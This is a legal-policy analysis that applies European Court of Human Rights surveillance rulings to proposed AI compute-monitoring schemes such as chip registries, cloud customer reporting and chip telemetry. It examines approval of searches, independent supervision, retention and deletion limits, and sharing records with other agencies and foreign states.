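A government might argue that a permanent chip registry needs no separate authorisation because the legislature has already approved it. The argument is strong if the statute fixes which chips to list, what to record and for what purpose, since officials then have little left to decide. It is much weaker if a minister can later add regions, lower the threshold or require new kinds of telemetry. Those decisions define the scope of the monitoring, so under the full list of safeguards an independent body should approve them.

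### Approval for searches

An agency's selectors, or search terms, determine whose data an analyst may see, so the Court requires the authorisation to identify at least their types or categories. The Court requires further safeguards for strong selectors linked to identifiable individuals. The agency must record why each of these selectors is necessary and proportionate, and someone, who may work for the same agency, must check those reasons separately and objectively before the analyst uses the selector.

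The British and Dutch governments had argued that having to explain selectors in the authorisation would seriously restrict bulk interception. The British tribunal that heard surveillance complaints had called including selectors in warrants "entirely unrealistic". The Court accepted part of this argument. Agencies use many selectors, often technical combinations of numbers or letters, and need to change them quickly, so the Court asked only that the authorisation identify categories of selectors.

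The argument would be less convincing for compute monitoring. Most searches would look for a number of chips, a country or a customer's name, all of which an outsider can understand. There would also be far fewer AI developers to search for than people who send messages across a border.

The British system met neither requirement. Applications for warrants did not include categories of selectors, so nobody could assess them at that stage. When analysts added a selector, they chose a reason from a drop-down menu and typed an explanation of why the search was necessary and proportionate. The supervising commissioner could audit these records, and in 2016 he said he was impressed by their quality. But analysts did not need prior approval to use a person's name or email address as a selector, and the Court held that good records and later audits did not make up for this.

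British law required an analyst to get the minister's personal approval before reading the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands. This rule did not cover related communications data. The government told the Court that the minister could not approve each search of that data because analysts might make many thousands every week about people known or believed to be in the country. A compute agency that expected to make that many searches about individuals would have a similar problem, but it would also have to explain why it needed so many.

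In Sweden, selectors relating directly to an individual were allowed only if they were of "exceptional importance" to the intelligence work. The official papers accompanying the law gave the example of a national crisis after a cyberattack on vital systems, when the authorities must quickly identify the attackers. The Foreign Intelligence Court checked compliance with this rule, which the Strasbourg judges thought could provide useful extra protection.

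They also noted weaknesses. Sweden had not explained how its court applied the rule in practice, and the court could apparently approve categories of selectors without seeing the individual names. A request might also contain several thousand selectors, which would make it hard to judge whether each was proportionate.

### Searching for many customers or for one

Suppose a government holds cloud customer reports on 2,000 large customers, and the full list of safeguards applies. An analyst searches for every customer using more than 5,000 chips and gets 40 results. Another analyst searches for everything about Maria Lindqvist, a researcher who rents chips in her own name.

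The first search is for a level of activity and resembles the complex queries that GCHQ used to pick out messages of interest. An independent body should approve searches by number of chips as a category in advance, preferably with a minimum for N. The analyst would record the reason for each search but would probably not need separate approval to run it.

The search for Lindqvist uses a strong selector. Even if her name belongs to an approved category, the analyst would have to give reasons for searching for her in particular, and a colleague with no part in the investigation would have to approve them. The reasons would have to be more specific than "national security", such as "Customs records suggest that she passed 600 controlled chips to a listed company in March", which the colleague could check.

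| Step | Every customer using more than N chips | One named person |
|---|---|---|
| **Before monitoring starts** | Independent body approves the purpose and this type of search | Independent body approves the purpose and searches by name |
| **Before the search** | Analyst records the reason | Analyst records the reason, and another official checks and approves it |
| **Before an analyst opens a file** | Analyst explains why that customer's file is necessary | Analyst explains why each part of the person's file is necessary |
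| **Afterwards** | Independent supervisor can inspect the search and the files opened | The same, with priority for inspection |

The third step is based on the British code of practice, which required analysts to justify access to a particular communication before they opened it. The Court counted this in the system's favour. Under this step, if a search by number of chips returns 40 results, that does not automatically justify opening all 40 files.

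An analyst could also use the first search for the same purpose as the second. If only one customer uses more than 90,000 chips and the analyst knows who it is, the analyst can find that customer by setting N at 90,000, without entering a name. The law should therefore require the stricter approval whenever an analyst expects a search to identify a particular person. The Court has not decided this point, but such a rule would fit its reasoning, which depends on whether a search targets an individual.

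If the named customer is a company, the stricter rule may not apply, because the Court wrote it for selectors linked to "identifiable individuals". A search for a multinational's name reveals little about any one employee, but a search for a one-person company, or for the director of a larger one, reveals much more and should need the same approval as the search for Lindqvist. Requiring a second official's approval for every search by name would be simpler and, with only 2,000 customers, not a great burden.

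### Supervision while monitoring runs

The Court requires an independent authority to supervise every stage of surveillance, because independent approval at the start does not show what an agency does afterwards. These stages include the choice and use of selectors and the storage, sharing and deletion of data. The authority must be able to judge whether the agency's actions are necessary and proportionate, so the agency must keep detailed records.

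Supervision also matters for surveillance that does not involve interception. ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 1/26* (2026) lists the lack of any provisions for effective oversight among the defects the Court found in Bulgaria's rules on undercover agents in *Green Alliance*. A government therefore could not safely leave an intrusive telemetry scheme unsupervised just because the scheme intercepted no messages.

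The United Kingdom passed this part of the test, even though its authorisation procedure failed. The Interception of Communications Commissioner had to be a current or former senior judge and was independent of both government and parliament. Officials had to give him any document he needed. In 2016 his office inspected each of the nine interception agencies once and each of the four main warrant-issuing departments twice. The inspectors examined 970 warrants, equal to 61 per cent of the number in force at the end of the year and 32 per cent of the new warrants issued that year.

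The inspectors chose a sample of warrants across different types of crime and security threat, focusing on sensitive cases. They then spent several days reading the documents, including analysts' reasons for adding selectors, and interviewed staff about anything unclear. After each inspection they sent formal recommendations to the head of the agency, who had two months to report on progress. The Commissioner also published annual reports, which from 2013 had no confidential annexes.

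The Court considered this supervision independent and effective. Compute schemes should not adopt the figures as a quota, however, because one bulk warrant can cover a huge number of searches. A supervisor who read 61 per cent of the warrants might still see only a small fraction of the selectors. Sampling the searches would be more useful for compute monitoring, and if there were only a few hundred searches by name each year, the supervisor could read them all.

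Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate carried out 102 inspections in eight years. It could examine selectors and order the signals agency to stop improper collection or destroy the data. The Court also found this supervision effective, but later criticised how the Inspectorate handled complaints from the public.

The Swedish agency logged every search by its analysts. When they searched a collection containing personal data, the log showed the selectors, the time, the analyst's name and the reason. But only the agency's internal instructions required this logging, and the Court held that the duty must be set out in law. It called the omission a shortcoming but gave it limited weight, because the Inspectorate supervised all the agency's work and there was no reason to think that the logs did not exist. A compute monitoring law should specify what officials must log, since an agency can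 remove a duty that appears only in its own instructions.

### Direct access in Russia

In the Russian case, there was no reliable record of interceptions and no independent supervisor, and the authorities could intercept communications through equipment on mobile operators' networks without first showing the operator a judge's order. The Court considers a duty to show the order an important safeguard because it ensures that someone outside the agency sees an authorisation before each interception.

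The operators also had to keep databases of all subscribers, and of the services they used, for three years, and the secret services had direct remote access to these databases. The Court considered this together with the direct access to calls and concluded that a system in which officials could intercept anyone's communications without showing an order to anybody was "particularly prone to abuse".

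The rules barred the equipment from logging interceptions, so a supervisor could not discover any made without a judge's approval. Roman Zakharov had found two court orders that approved interception retrospectively. One, from October 2002, covered several periods between April and October 2001. The Court regarded such examples as signs of arbitrary and abusive surveillance.

Prosecutors carried out most of the supervision of authorised interception. They could inspect the agencies, read confidential documents and act against breaches of the law, but the Court found several problems:

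- The Prosecutor General appointed and dismissed them after consulting the regional executive authorities.
- The same offices approved investigators' requests for interception and then supervised the results.
- They could not examine the security services' methods, and could inspect interception for counter-intelligence only if someone complained. Since the authorities did not tell people about it, complaints were unlikely.
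- Their reports were confidential, and gave only statistics that did not separate interception from other investigative measures.

Prosecutors' access to documents was also doubtful in practice. In 2007 an official from the Prosecutor General's office telephoned a campaign group to ask for the unpublished annexes to the order on operators' equipment, because the office could not get them from the communications ministry. The Russian government provided no inspection reports or other examples to show that supervision worked, and the Court found the supervision ineffective.

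A supervisor does not have to be a judge. The Court has accepted members of parliament from both the majority and the opposition, and people qualified for high judicial office who were appointed by a prime minister. It rejected a Bulgarian interior minister who was directly involved in commissioning surveillance equipment. For the same reason, a government AI institute that chooses which training runs to investigate should not also supervise the investigations, even if it has expertise in AI.

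### Telemetry sent straight to an agency

If AI chips sent telemetry directly to a government agency, the agency would receive it without showing anyone an order, as in Russia. That alone would probably not make the scheme unlawful, because the Court allows bulk interception, where an agency also cannot show a separate order for each message. In the Russian case, the Court treated direct access as a reason to examine supervision with particular care, and found it inadequate.

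The safeguards needed would depend largely on whether officials could change what the chips sent. If every chip could send only a daily report of its total operations, officials could not single out a customer during collection, as an officer can with equipment for listening to a chosen telephone. They could still misuse the data later, so controls on searches would be the main protection.

The scheme would resemble Russia's much more closely if the agency could send a command that made one laboratory's chips upload code or training data. If no court, company or supervisor saw the command, and the system kept no record of it, the scheme would have the same main defects as the Russian one. It could even be more intrusive, because training sets may contain personal data. By analogy with *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the Court would very probably find a violation.

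A software update could turn the first scheme into the second. The authorisation should therefore cover the software that determines what the chips report, and the agency should need new approval before adding another kind of reading. It would be safer still if the agency could not install an update by itself.

### A company between the chips and the state

Telemetry could instead go to a chipmaker or cloud firm, which would release it only after seeing an order for specific data. This would provide the check that Russia lacked. The company could notice if an order had expired or named a different customer. It would also keep its own record of the request, which a supervisor could compare with the agency's log.

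The law would have to require a company to see an order before releasing any data to an agency, and the monitoring system would have to prevent the agency from getting the data any other way. It is not enough for the company to own the equipment or store the data, since Russian operators did both. If a chipmaker gave an agency a permanent login to its telemetry database, the agency could search it as freely as if the chips had reported to the agency directly.

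Nvidia, which already receives data through Fleet Intelligence, could act as this kind of gatekeeper, but it depends on the US Commerce Department for export licences, which gives it a commercial reason not to question the department's requests. A European cloud firm could face similar pressure from a government that was also a large customer. Either company might catch obvious errors in an order, but it would be a poor judge of whether the monitoring was necessary, especially as it would not normally see the evidence.

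In Sweden, a public body, the Inspectorate, connected the signals agency to a cable only after checking that the requested access matched the court's permit. A telemetry law could similarly give an independent authority control over the encryption keys or the data connection. The authority would then be partly responsible for an operation that it also had to supervise, but the government could reduce this conflict by assigning access control and supervision to different bodies.

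Storing data with a company does not make it acceptable to collect everything, either. ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights*, a commentary on the Polish case, reports that the Court found it was not necessary in a democratic society to make technology companies retain communications data indiscriminately for possible future use by the authorities. Totals of computing operations reveal less than communications data, so the Court might treat them more leniently. A company's detailed logs of when each user worked would be harder to distinguish from communications data.

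### Tamper-evident logs

Ordinary logs are only useful if nobody can secretly change them. A tamper-evident log gives each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If an official deletes entry 400 to hide an improper search for a journalist's cloud account, the fingerprint of entry 401 no longer matches the entry before it, which reveals the deletion.

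The official could recalculate every fingerprint from entry 401 onwards. To guard against this, the agency would have to involve an outside body, for example by sending it the latest fingerprint every night. The recalculated log would then not match the outside body's copy. Even the technical protection therefore depends partly on someone outside the agency.

Such a log would be a good answer to the Russian ban on recording interceptions, but it would show only that nobody had changed the entries later, not that they were true or complete. An analyst could enter a false reason for a search, or photograph a screen after a legitimate one. If every analyst chose "national security" from a menu, the log would be almost useless even if it were intact. A supervisor would still have to read the entries, question the analysts and decide whether their reasons were good enough.

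### Designs that reveal only a yes or a no

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a secure processor that reports only whether a computation complied with a rule. It would protect privacy better than any agency's promise not to look at the data, because the agency would never receive most of it.

The protection is weaker if officials can ask as many questions as they like. Suppose they want to know the minute at which a researcher started work. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, and each yes-or-no answer can halve the range:

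- Did she start before noon? Yes, so 720 minutes remain.
- Did she start before 6 a.m.? No, so 360 remain.
- Did she start before 9 a.m.? Yes, so 180 remain.

Since 2¹¹ is 2,048, eleven questions are always enough to find the exact minute. The agency could repeat this every day and build a detailed record of her working life without receiving a raw log. An independent body should therefore approve the questions and limit how often officials can ask them.

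A single one-word answer can also be sensitive. The question "Is this customer Maria Lindqvist?" contains a strong selector, so it should need the same reasons and approval as an ordinary search for her name.

The processor can correctly apply a bad rule. It cannot determine whether a compute threshold has become outdated, or whether an official chose a question to harass a critic. A fault may also cause it to give a wrong answer. The Court expects a supervisor who can assess necessity and proportionality, which requires human judgement. These designs can, however, leave the supervisor with much less data to oversee.

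### Control of the other schemes

Under the lighter test, a chip registry would probably not need independent approval for each entry or routine search. Independent data protection authorities could supervise it, as in *Breyer*. Huizenga's text appoints no outside supervisor, so a European government that copied it should add one. That government should also require approval for each search for an individual if intelligence officers can use the registry secretly.

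Location checks reveal little about people, so independent approval before each check would probably be unnecessary. But few checks would lead to a trial, so operators would seldom have the later court review that counted in Germany's favour in *Uzun*. A supervisor should be able to examine how officials choose between electronic checks, audits and company statements, especially if they repeatedly send inspectors to the same operator.

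In **cloud customer reporting**, the cloud firm may do the first search itself. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, it would check customers against a "high-risk" profile. This profile is much like a category of selectors because it decides whose details reach the government. If the full list of safeguards applied, an independent body should approve the profile and any changes to it. A watch list of individuals would need separate reasons for each name.

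The supervisor would also need access to the cloud firm's records, because the government's files would cover only the customers the firm had reported. Without records of the other customers, the supervisor could not tell whether the firm had applied the profile fairly or had reported almost everyone with a foreign director. The duty to disclose documents should therefore apply to companies as well as officials.

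## Time limits, storage and deletion

An independent body that approves monitoring can judge only the facts in front of it at the time. Six months later, a suspected smuggler may have turned out to be an ordinary reseller while the agency is still collecting her records. The sixth criterion therefore requires the law to set three separate limits:

- the authorisation period, during which officials may collect data;
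- the retention period, the longest time for which they may keep the data;
- the duty to destroy data sooner, usually because nobody needs them any more.

A law can be sound on one of these and fail on another. The laws that the Court has examined differ widely on all three:

| Law | Authorisation period | Retention period | Duty to destroy data sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** (*Weber and Saravia*) | Three months, renewable | As long as necessary, with a review every six months | Yes, once the data were no longer needed |
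| **Russia** (*Zakharov*) | Six months, renewable | Six months if the person was not charged; after a trial, up to the judge | None for irrelevant material |
| **United Kingdom** (*Big Brother Watch*) | Six months for national security, three for serious crime, renewable | Normally two years at most | Yes, once the data were no longer needed |
| **Sweden** (*Centrum för rättvisa*) | Six months, renewable | One year for unprocessed material containing personal data | On several specific grounds, with no general rule for other material |
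| **Bulgaria** (*Ekimdzhiev*) | Up to two years at first for national security | Fifteen years for national security material | Clear for original recordings, not for evidence made from them |

### When an authorisation ends

The Court has not set a maximum length for surveillance. It leaves that to national authorities, provided the law makes clear when an authorisation expires, on what conditions they can renew it and when they must cancel it.

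In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the Court accepted the rules on the expiry and renewal of interception, but not those on cancellation. A judge could extend interception by up to six months at a time, after a fresh examination of all the relevant material. The code of criminal procedure required the authorities to stop once interception was no longer necessary, but the statute on interception outside criminal proceedings did not. People monitored because of undefined "events or activities" endangering security therefore had less protection than people under criminal investigation.

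Swedish law also had no express duty to cancel surveillance that was no longer needed, but the European Court of Human Rights gave this gap much less weight in *Centrum för rättvisa*. The authority that had asked for the intelligence could withdraw its request, and the Inspectorate could intervene. The Court also thought that, whatever the statute required, deciding whether an intelligence operation was still useful would depend on secret internal assessments. A compute monitoring law with strong supervision might survive the same omission, but including an express duty to stop would burden the government very little.

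Bulgarian judges could initially authorise targeted surveillance on national security grounds for up to two years. In *Ekimdzhiev*, the European Court of Human Rights found that this long period, combined with the unclear limits of "national security", significantly weakened the judges' control. The government said that in practice the courts never went beyond six months, but no statute imposed that limit.

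The Court objected to length and vagueness together, so it might accept a year-long authorisation more readily if the stated purpose were to find training runs above a published threshold than if it were to protect "national security". No known ruling settles this. Six months is safer, because the Court has accepted it in the Russian, British and Swedish cases.

### Retention periods that nobody could read

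The British code of practice required each intelligence service to set maximum retention periods for different kinds of material, based on how intrusive the material was. The periods were normally no longer than two years, and the supervising commissioner had to agree to them. Where possible, computers deleted material automatically when its retention period ended. The services' internal rules required a senior official's approval to keep anything longer.

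The British government told the Strasbourg court that, in practice, GCHQ deleted most material much sooner. If GCHQ searched traffic only for strong selectors, such as email addresses, it immediately discarded everything that did not match. If it also had to run complex queries, it kept the traffic for a few days. It normally kept messages it selected for examination for no more than a few months, although it could keep intelligence reports that cited them for longer.

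In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights found the published rules clear enough for the content of messages, and said only that it would have been "desirable" to include the shorter periods. GCHQ kept related communications data for up to several months even when they matched no search, because analysts might identify a threat by combining data that looked worthless on their own. The Court accepted this reason for treating the data differently from content, but readers of the code could not have known about the difference. It held that the retention periods for these data had to appear in legislation or other general measures for the law to be foreseeable.

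Telemetry about power use or memory traffic is more like communications data than message content, so the firmer rule probably applies. A government could not safely write "two years" into the law and rely on its engineers' habit of deleting everything after a week. The one-week limit should be in the law, or at least in a public code.

Bulgaria had a worse version of this problem. In *Ekimdzhiev and others v. Bulgaria*, the European Court of Human Rights said that one of the defects of the country's surveillance laws was that the authorities had not made their internal rules on storage and destruction accessible to the public. There were also no public rules on how to store national security material during the fifteen years the authorities had to keep it.

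### Destroying what nobody needs

Officials must delete clearly irrelevant data before the retention period ends, even if that period is short. Russian law required the authorities to destroy intercepted material after six months if they had not charged the person concerned. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the Court considered six months reasonable in itself but criticised the lack of any duty to destroy irrelevant data immediately. It held that automatically storing clearly irrelevant data for six months could not be justified under Article 8. If the person stood trial, the judge could decide afterwards whether to keep or destroy the material, but the law set no criteria for that decision, and the Court found it insufficiently clear.

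Germany's G 10 Act had the most detailed rules. Every six months, the authorities had to check whether they still needed the personal data they held. If not, they had to destroy the data and record the destruction in minutes. For most of the data, an official qualified to be a judge had to supervise the destruction. Agencies that received data from the intelligence service had to carry out the same check. These agencies could keep unneeded data only if separating it from useful information was impossible or would take unreasonable effort, and they could not use the unneeded data they kept.

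The applicants in *Weber and Saravia* objected to the destruction of data as well as to the monitoring. They argued that leaving destruction to the agencies involved invited abuse, and that people were entitled to know when an agency destroyed data about them. The objection makes sense because an agency that deletes a file may also be deleting the proof that it broke the law.

Germany's constitutional court had already ruled that data could be destroyed only six months after the person had been told about the monitoring, so that there was time to go to court. In the meantime, the G 10 Act required the agency to block access to data that it kept solely for judicial review. The European Court of Human Rights counted both the destruction rules and this exception in Germany's favour.

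Compute records need a similar exception. If an operator loses its supply of chips because of a failed location check, the agency should keep the result until the operator has had time to contest it, but should not use it for anything else.

Logs of officials' searches also need a time limit. In Germany, the minutes of the monitoring process could be used only to review data protection, and the authorities had to delete them at the end of the following year. A log must be kept longer than the data it describes so that a supervisor still has something to inspect after the data are deleted. In the tamper-evident logs described earlier, officials should enter a reference number for each file rather than copy its contents, because they could not delete a customer's details from the log without breaking the chain of fingerprints.

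### Records that contain no personal data

Most compute records are about machines and companies, so a government might assume that it needs no deletion rules beyond those in ordinary data protection law, which protects individuals.

Sweden's signals agency had to destroy several kinds of material, including intelligence about a named individual if it proved unimportant and certain exchanges between suspects and their lawyers. It could keep unprocessed material containing personal data for up to a year. The foundation that brought the case against Sweden pointed out that the limits on storage and destruction did not cover material without personal data, and the government did not specifically respond to this point.

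The Court accepted that personal data deserve special rules, but held that the law must also contain a general rule on destroying other intercepted material where keeping it could affect Article 8 rights, such as a company's or foundation's right to respect for its correspondence. At a minimum, the law should require the agency to delete material that is no longer relevant. The Court thought that the existing rules left few items uncovered, and at that point in the judgment it called the gap a "procedural shortcoming". The gap still appears in the judgment's headnote among the failings for which Sweden's other safeguards did not sufficiently compensate.

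A deletion rule limited to personal data would let the agency keep any other data forever. This matters most for workload telemetry that copies a company's code, internal messages or training data, because such a copy could include the company's correspondence even if it contains no information about any living person.

The Swedish ruling is much less helpful to a company that wants its name removed from a chip registry, because a registry entry is not correspondence. Even so, a clause requiring officials to delete any record that no longer serves the scheme's purpose is easy to draft, and they would not have to decide whether each record contains personal data.

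### Keeping everybody's data for six months

Six months was a reasonable time for Russia to store intercepted material, at least where it was relevant, but it is not necessarily a safe period for every kind of data. Bulgaria required all communications companies to keep all their users' communications data for six months so that various authorities could request it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Information Note on the Court’s case-law 258*, Bulgaria's laws fell short of the minimum safeguards for such a system.

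The periods in two later cases were longer. Slovenia had made companies keep telephone data for fourteen months and other communications data for eight. Its constitutional court annulled these duties in 2014, partly because the legislature had not explained why it needed those periods. It also ordered the companies to destroy the data at once. The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights notes in its summary of the case law that the Strasbourg judges applied stricter scrutiny in *Škoberne*, the Slovenian case, because the duty had covered every user. In *Podchasov*, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) also criticised Russia's blanket storage duty, which ran for up to a year.

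Under these rulings, it is risky for a government to choose a retention period without giving a reason, especially when the law covers people whom nobody suspects. The rulings do not set a period that is always lawful. If a telemetry law required cloud firms to keep detailed logs of every user's activity for six months, the government would have to explain why three months, or a single monthly total, would not be enough.

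### Chip registry: what should expire?

A chip registry is designed to be permanent because it has to track each chip from one owner to the next, so a six-month authorisation would make little sense. The law could instead tie the time limit to the chip's working life, limit how long past owners' entries are kept, or set a time limit on the registry itself.

The simplest rule is to delete an entry when the owner scraps the chip. The registry loses little, because a destroyed chip can no longer train a model. Officials would need proof of destruction, though, or a smuggler could report a chip as scrap and ship it abroad. The rule also does little to protect former owners' privacy. Suppose a sole trader buys a chip in 2027 and sells it in 2029, and its last owner scraps it in 2036. The sole trader's name would stay in the registry for seven years after he sold the chip.

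The legislature could also make the whole registry lapse unless it renewed the law, say every five years. This would guard against the registry outliving the export controls it was meant to enforce, and ministers would have to show whether it had helped catch any smugglers. But each renewal would extend every entry at once, including the sole trader's.

The main time limit should therefore apply to past owners' entries, and it could follow the rule in *Breyer*. German telephone companies had to delete a SIM card customer's details at the end of the calendar year after the one in which the contract ended. The Court did not consider this storage period too long, because criminal investigations take time. Under the same rule, officials would delete the sole trader's name at the end of 2030.

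Investigators would object that this destroys the record of who owned the chip. If customs officers find it in an embargoed country in 2033, they will want to know everyone who has owned it. This is a good objection, and it should probably prevail for companies, whose claim under Article 8 is weak in any case. A limit of five years after each sale, the usual record-keeping period under American export rules, would still have covered a discovery in 2033.

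For individuals, the law could borrow the German idea of blocking. At the end of 2030, the registry would replace the sole trader's name with a code, and officials could look up the code only if that chip turned up in an investigation. The blocked name would also need a final deletion date. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Court found a violation because the police could indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted. A record of a chip purchase is far less sensitive than DNA, but the case makes it hard to argue that a person's record can be kept forever just because it might help an investigator.

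### Cloud customer reporting: when does the period start?

The two-year retention period in the 2024 American proposal would have started only when an account closed or became idle. For names and addresses, this is only slightly longer than the period in *Breyer*.

Keeping connection records until two years after an account closes is much too long. If a researcher opened an account in 2026 and closed it in 2036, the cloud firm would have to keep the record of her first connection until 2038, twelve years after she made it. The period should start on the day of each connection and last months rather than years, unless the government can explain why it needs longer.

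A report to the government needs a different rule. If an official looks into a customer whom a cloud firm has reported as high-risk and finds nothing wrong, the report is no longer relevant to its purpose. By analogy with *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, the official should delete it then, or once any period for a complaint has ended, rather than wait for a general limit of two or five years. A legislature that adopted Egan and Heim's scheme would have to add both rules.

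### Location and workload logs: deletion by machine

A scheme that checked the location of 10,000 chips every hour would record 87.6 million results a year, nearly all of them showing that a chip was where it should be. No official could review so many results one by one, so the system should delete them automatically, as GCHQ's systems did with most of what they collected.

A successful result loses most of its value when the next check also succeeds, so keeping it for thirty days would probably be enough. Officials could keep a failed result until they had found the cause. An agency might answer that old results can be valuable in combination. Slowly lengthening reply times, for instance, could suggest that someone had moved a chip or was relaying its answers from elsewhere. The British government made a similar argument for communications data, and the Court accepted several months on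 that basis. The argument could justify several months here if the agency could show that the method worked and if the law stated the period.

A large training run can last most of a year, but an agency can add up the run's operations without storing detailed workload telemetry for that long if it keeps a running total. Each night the system would add the day's operations to the total, and it would delete the detailed readings after a short interval for correcting errors. By the end, the agency would hold only the total, without a detailed record of anyone's work.

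The running total also needs an end date, because it no longer serves the scheme's purpose once a run has finished below the threshold. The law would have to define when a run counts as finished, perhaps after a set number of weeks without activity. Otherwise, a developer could pause training briefly to reset the count.

### A training run that outlasts its authorisation

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak. An agency has a six-month authorisation to use telemetry to detect training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations.

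1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 25 million seconds ≈ 289 days

The authorisation would expire after about 182 days, when the run had reached 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63 per cent of the threshold. With three-month orders like Germany's, the agency would need three renewals to monitor the run until it crossed the threshold.

The authorisation period and the duty to destroy data could conflict. If the law required the agency to delete everything when an authorisation expired, and the count then restarted at zero, a run at this speed would never appear to reach 10²⁵. The law should let the agency keep the running total if the independent body renews the authorisation, and require the agency to delete it if the body refuses.

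The body should not renew automatically just because the run is still going. British officials had to include everything that the original application contained, together with an assessment of what the interception had achieved so far and an explanation of why it was still necessary and proportionate. Bulgarian law required a full account of any results. On that model, the agency's application on day 182 should set out:

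- the running total and how the agency calculated it;
- the date on which the run would cross the threshold at its current speed;
- the evidence that the operations belong to one training run rather than to several unrelated jobs;
- why a less intrusive source, such as a monthly figure from the cloud firm, would not be enough;
- which kinds of reading have proved useful, and confirmation that the agency has stopped collecting and deleted the rest.

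The application should not fail just because the run is still below the threshold, since the purpose of the monitoring is to detect the crossing. It might fail if activity had dropped sharply. If the developer had cut the run to 100 chips, the remaining 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would take almost three more years, and the agency would struggle to explain why it needed continuous telemetry in the meantime.

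An authorisation covering every large data centre would need a broader account, including how many runs the agency had found near or above the threshold. If the agency had found none after two years, it could argue that the monitoring deterred developers from hiding large runs, but the independent body would be right to ask for evidence.

For the single developer in the illustration, a four-month renewal would be enough, because the run needs 107 more days to reach the threshold. The agency should not automatically ask for another six months.

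## Passing records to other agencies and foreign states

The fifth criterion requires the law to set out the precautions officials must take before they pass material to anyone else. These precautions matter because a deletion rule binds only the agency that holds the record. Deleting the original does little to protect the person concerned if that agency has already sent a copy to the tax office or the US government.

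### Sharing between agencies in one country

Germany's Federal Intelligence Service could pass personal data from strategic monitoring to authorities that prevent and prosecute crime. In *Weber and Saravia*, the European Court of Human Rights called this a "fairly serious interference", because the service had collected the data without suspecting anyone in particular and the people concerned might now face prosecution. The Court nevertheless accepted the arrangement, because German law limited it in several ways:

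- the suspected offence had to be on a statutory list of serious offences;
- specific facts, and not just "factual indications", had to support the suspicion;
- an official qualified to be a judge had to take the decision;
- the service had to record the transfer in minutes;
- the independent G 10 Commission could check whether the service had met the statutory conditions.

The applicants objected that nobody independent examined the decision, because the official worked for the intelligence service. The Commission's power of review largely resolves this objection.

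Workload telemetry that shows when a researcher works would probably need similar conditions. An unusual number of night-time jobs should not be enough to justify sending her logs to the police, but an invoice showing that she had sold controlled chips to a listed company might be.

The marking rule that Germany's constitutional court imposed also helps after a transfer. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary, the German court reasoned that nobody could prevent unlawful use of the data unless their origin remained recognisable. An agency that passes on compute records could likewise label each one with its source, permitted purpose and deletion date.

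A chip registry under the lighter test would need fewer safeguards for sharing records. The European Court of Human Rights' *Breyer v. Germany* (2020) supports a simple rule that the statute must name the agencies that may request an entry, and each agency must also have its own legal basis for the request.

Giving another agency direct access to records is riskier than answering its individual requests, but the European Court of Human Rights does not rule it out. Sweden's signals agency could let the Security Police and the Armed Forces see the results of its analysis directly, so that they could assess terrorist threats at a strategic level. In *Centrum för rättvisa*, the Court saw no particular risk of abuse, because the law defined the arrangement clearly and few agencies could receive the material. By analogy, customs officers could probably have direct access to a list of unexplained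 failures in location checks. Giving them a permanent login to every chip's full location history would be harder to justify.

### The conditions for sending material abroad

Precautions for sharing were already on the Weber list, but the Court did not give specific guidance on them until 2021. By then some states were regularly sharing material with intelligence partners, or even letting those partners into their own systems. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for sending material from bulk interception to a foreign state or an international organisation:

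- the sending state must have collected and stored the material in a way that complies with the Convention;
- its law must state clearly when it may send such material;
- it must ensure that the recipient has safeguards capable of preventing abuse and disproportionate interference, including secure storage and limits on further disclosure;
- it must take extra care when the material clearly needs special confidentiality, as journalists' confidential material does;
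- the transfer must be subject to independent control.

The recipient does not have to protect the material as well as the sender does, and the sender does not necessarily need a new assurance before each transfer. A European government could therefore send records to the United States under a standing agreement, even if American law gave the people concerned weaker rights.

EU members may face a stricter standard. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque noted in a separate opinion that the EU's Court of Justice limits exchanges with foreign intelligence services whose protection is not "essentially equivalent" to that of EU law. He thought the Strasbourg court had set its standard too low.

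### Why the British rules passed

Britain's partners in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) could apparently see some of GCHQ's intercepted material on their own systems. The Court still found the British precautions adequate. The code of practice required the intelligence services to take reasonable steps to ensure that a foreign authority receiving the material had proper procedures for protecting it and would copy, distribute and keep no more than necessary. The foreign authority could not pass the material to a third country without the British agency's agreement, and had to return or securely destroy it when it was no longer needed.

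The services also had to take reasonable steps to mark confidential information as such, and to consult a legal adviser if they were unsure whether they could lawfully share it. The Court gave particular weight to oversight by the Interception of Communications Commissioner and the tribunal that heard complaints. This suggests that "independent control" does not always require independent approval of each transfer, though the Court did not say so directly.

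British law let the services disclose material that was "likely to become necessary" for an authorised purpose, but did not define that phrase. The Court thought this weakness did little harm, since only vetted people with a "need to know" could receive the material, and only as much of it as they needed. Pinto de Albuquerque objected that "need to know" concerns what suits the recipient, not proportionality. He has a point, because an official can need a record for his work even when sharing it does disproportionate harm to the person it describes.

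The Court also applied its first condition leniently. It noted that GCHQ had intercepted the material in accordance with British law, although it found in the same judgment that this law breached Article 8 because it did not require independent authorisation. A government should not count on the same leniency for a compute-monitoring scheme with a similar defect.

### Why Sweden's rules failed

Swedish law was worded so broadly that the signals agency could share intelligence with foreign partners whenever it thought this was in the national interest. The Court did not object to the breadth in itself, since nobody can list in advance every situation in which countries may need to cooperate. It also recognised that Sweden's safeguards on collecting and searching material gave some protection to any of it the agency later sent abroad.

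The serious defect was that no law required the agency to consider whether sharing was necessary and proportionate, given its effect on privacy. The agency could send information with no significant intelligence value even if this seriously compromised someone's privacy. The agency also did not have to check whether the recipient offered a minimum level of protection, although it lost control of the material after sending it.

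The government replied that the risk of abuse is limited because intelligence services share an interest in keeping each other's information secret. The Court found this insufficient. Secrecy protects the information from outsiders but does not stop the foreign service receiving it from misusing it. The Court had no example of such misuse, but it treated the gap in the law as enough.

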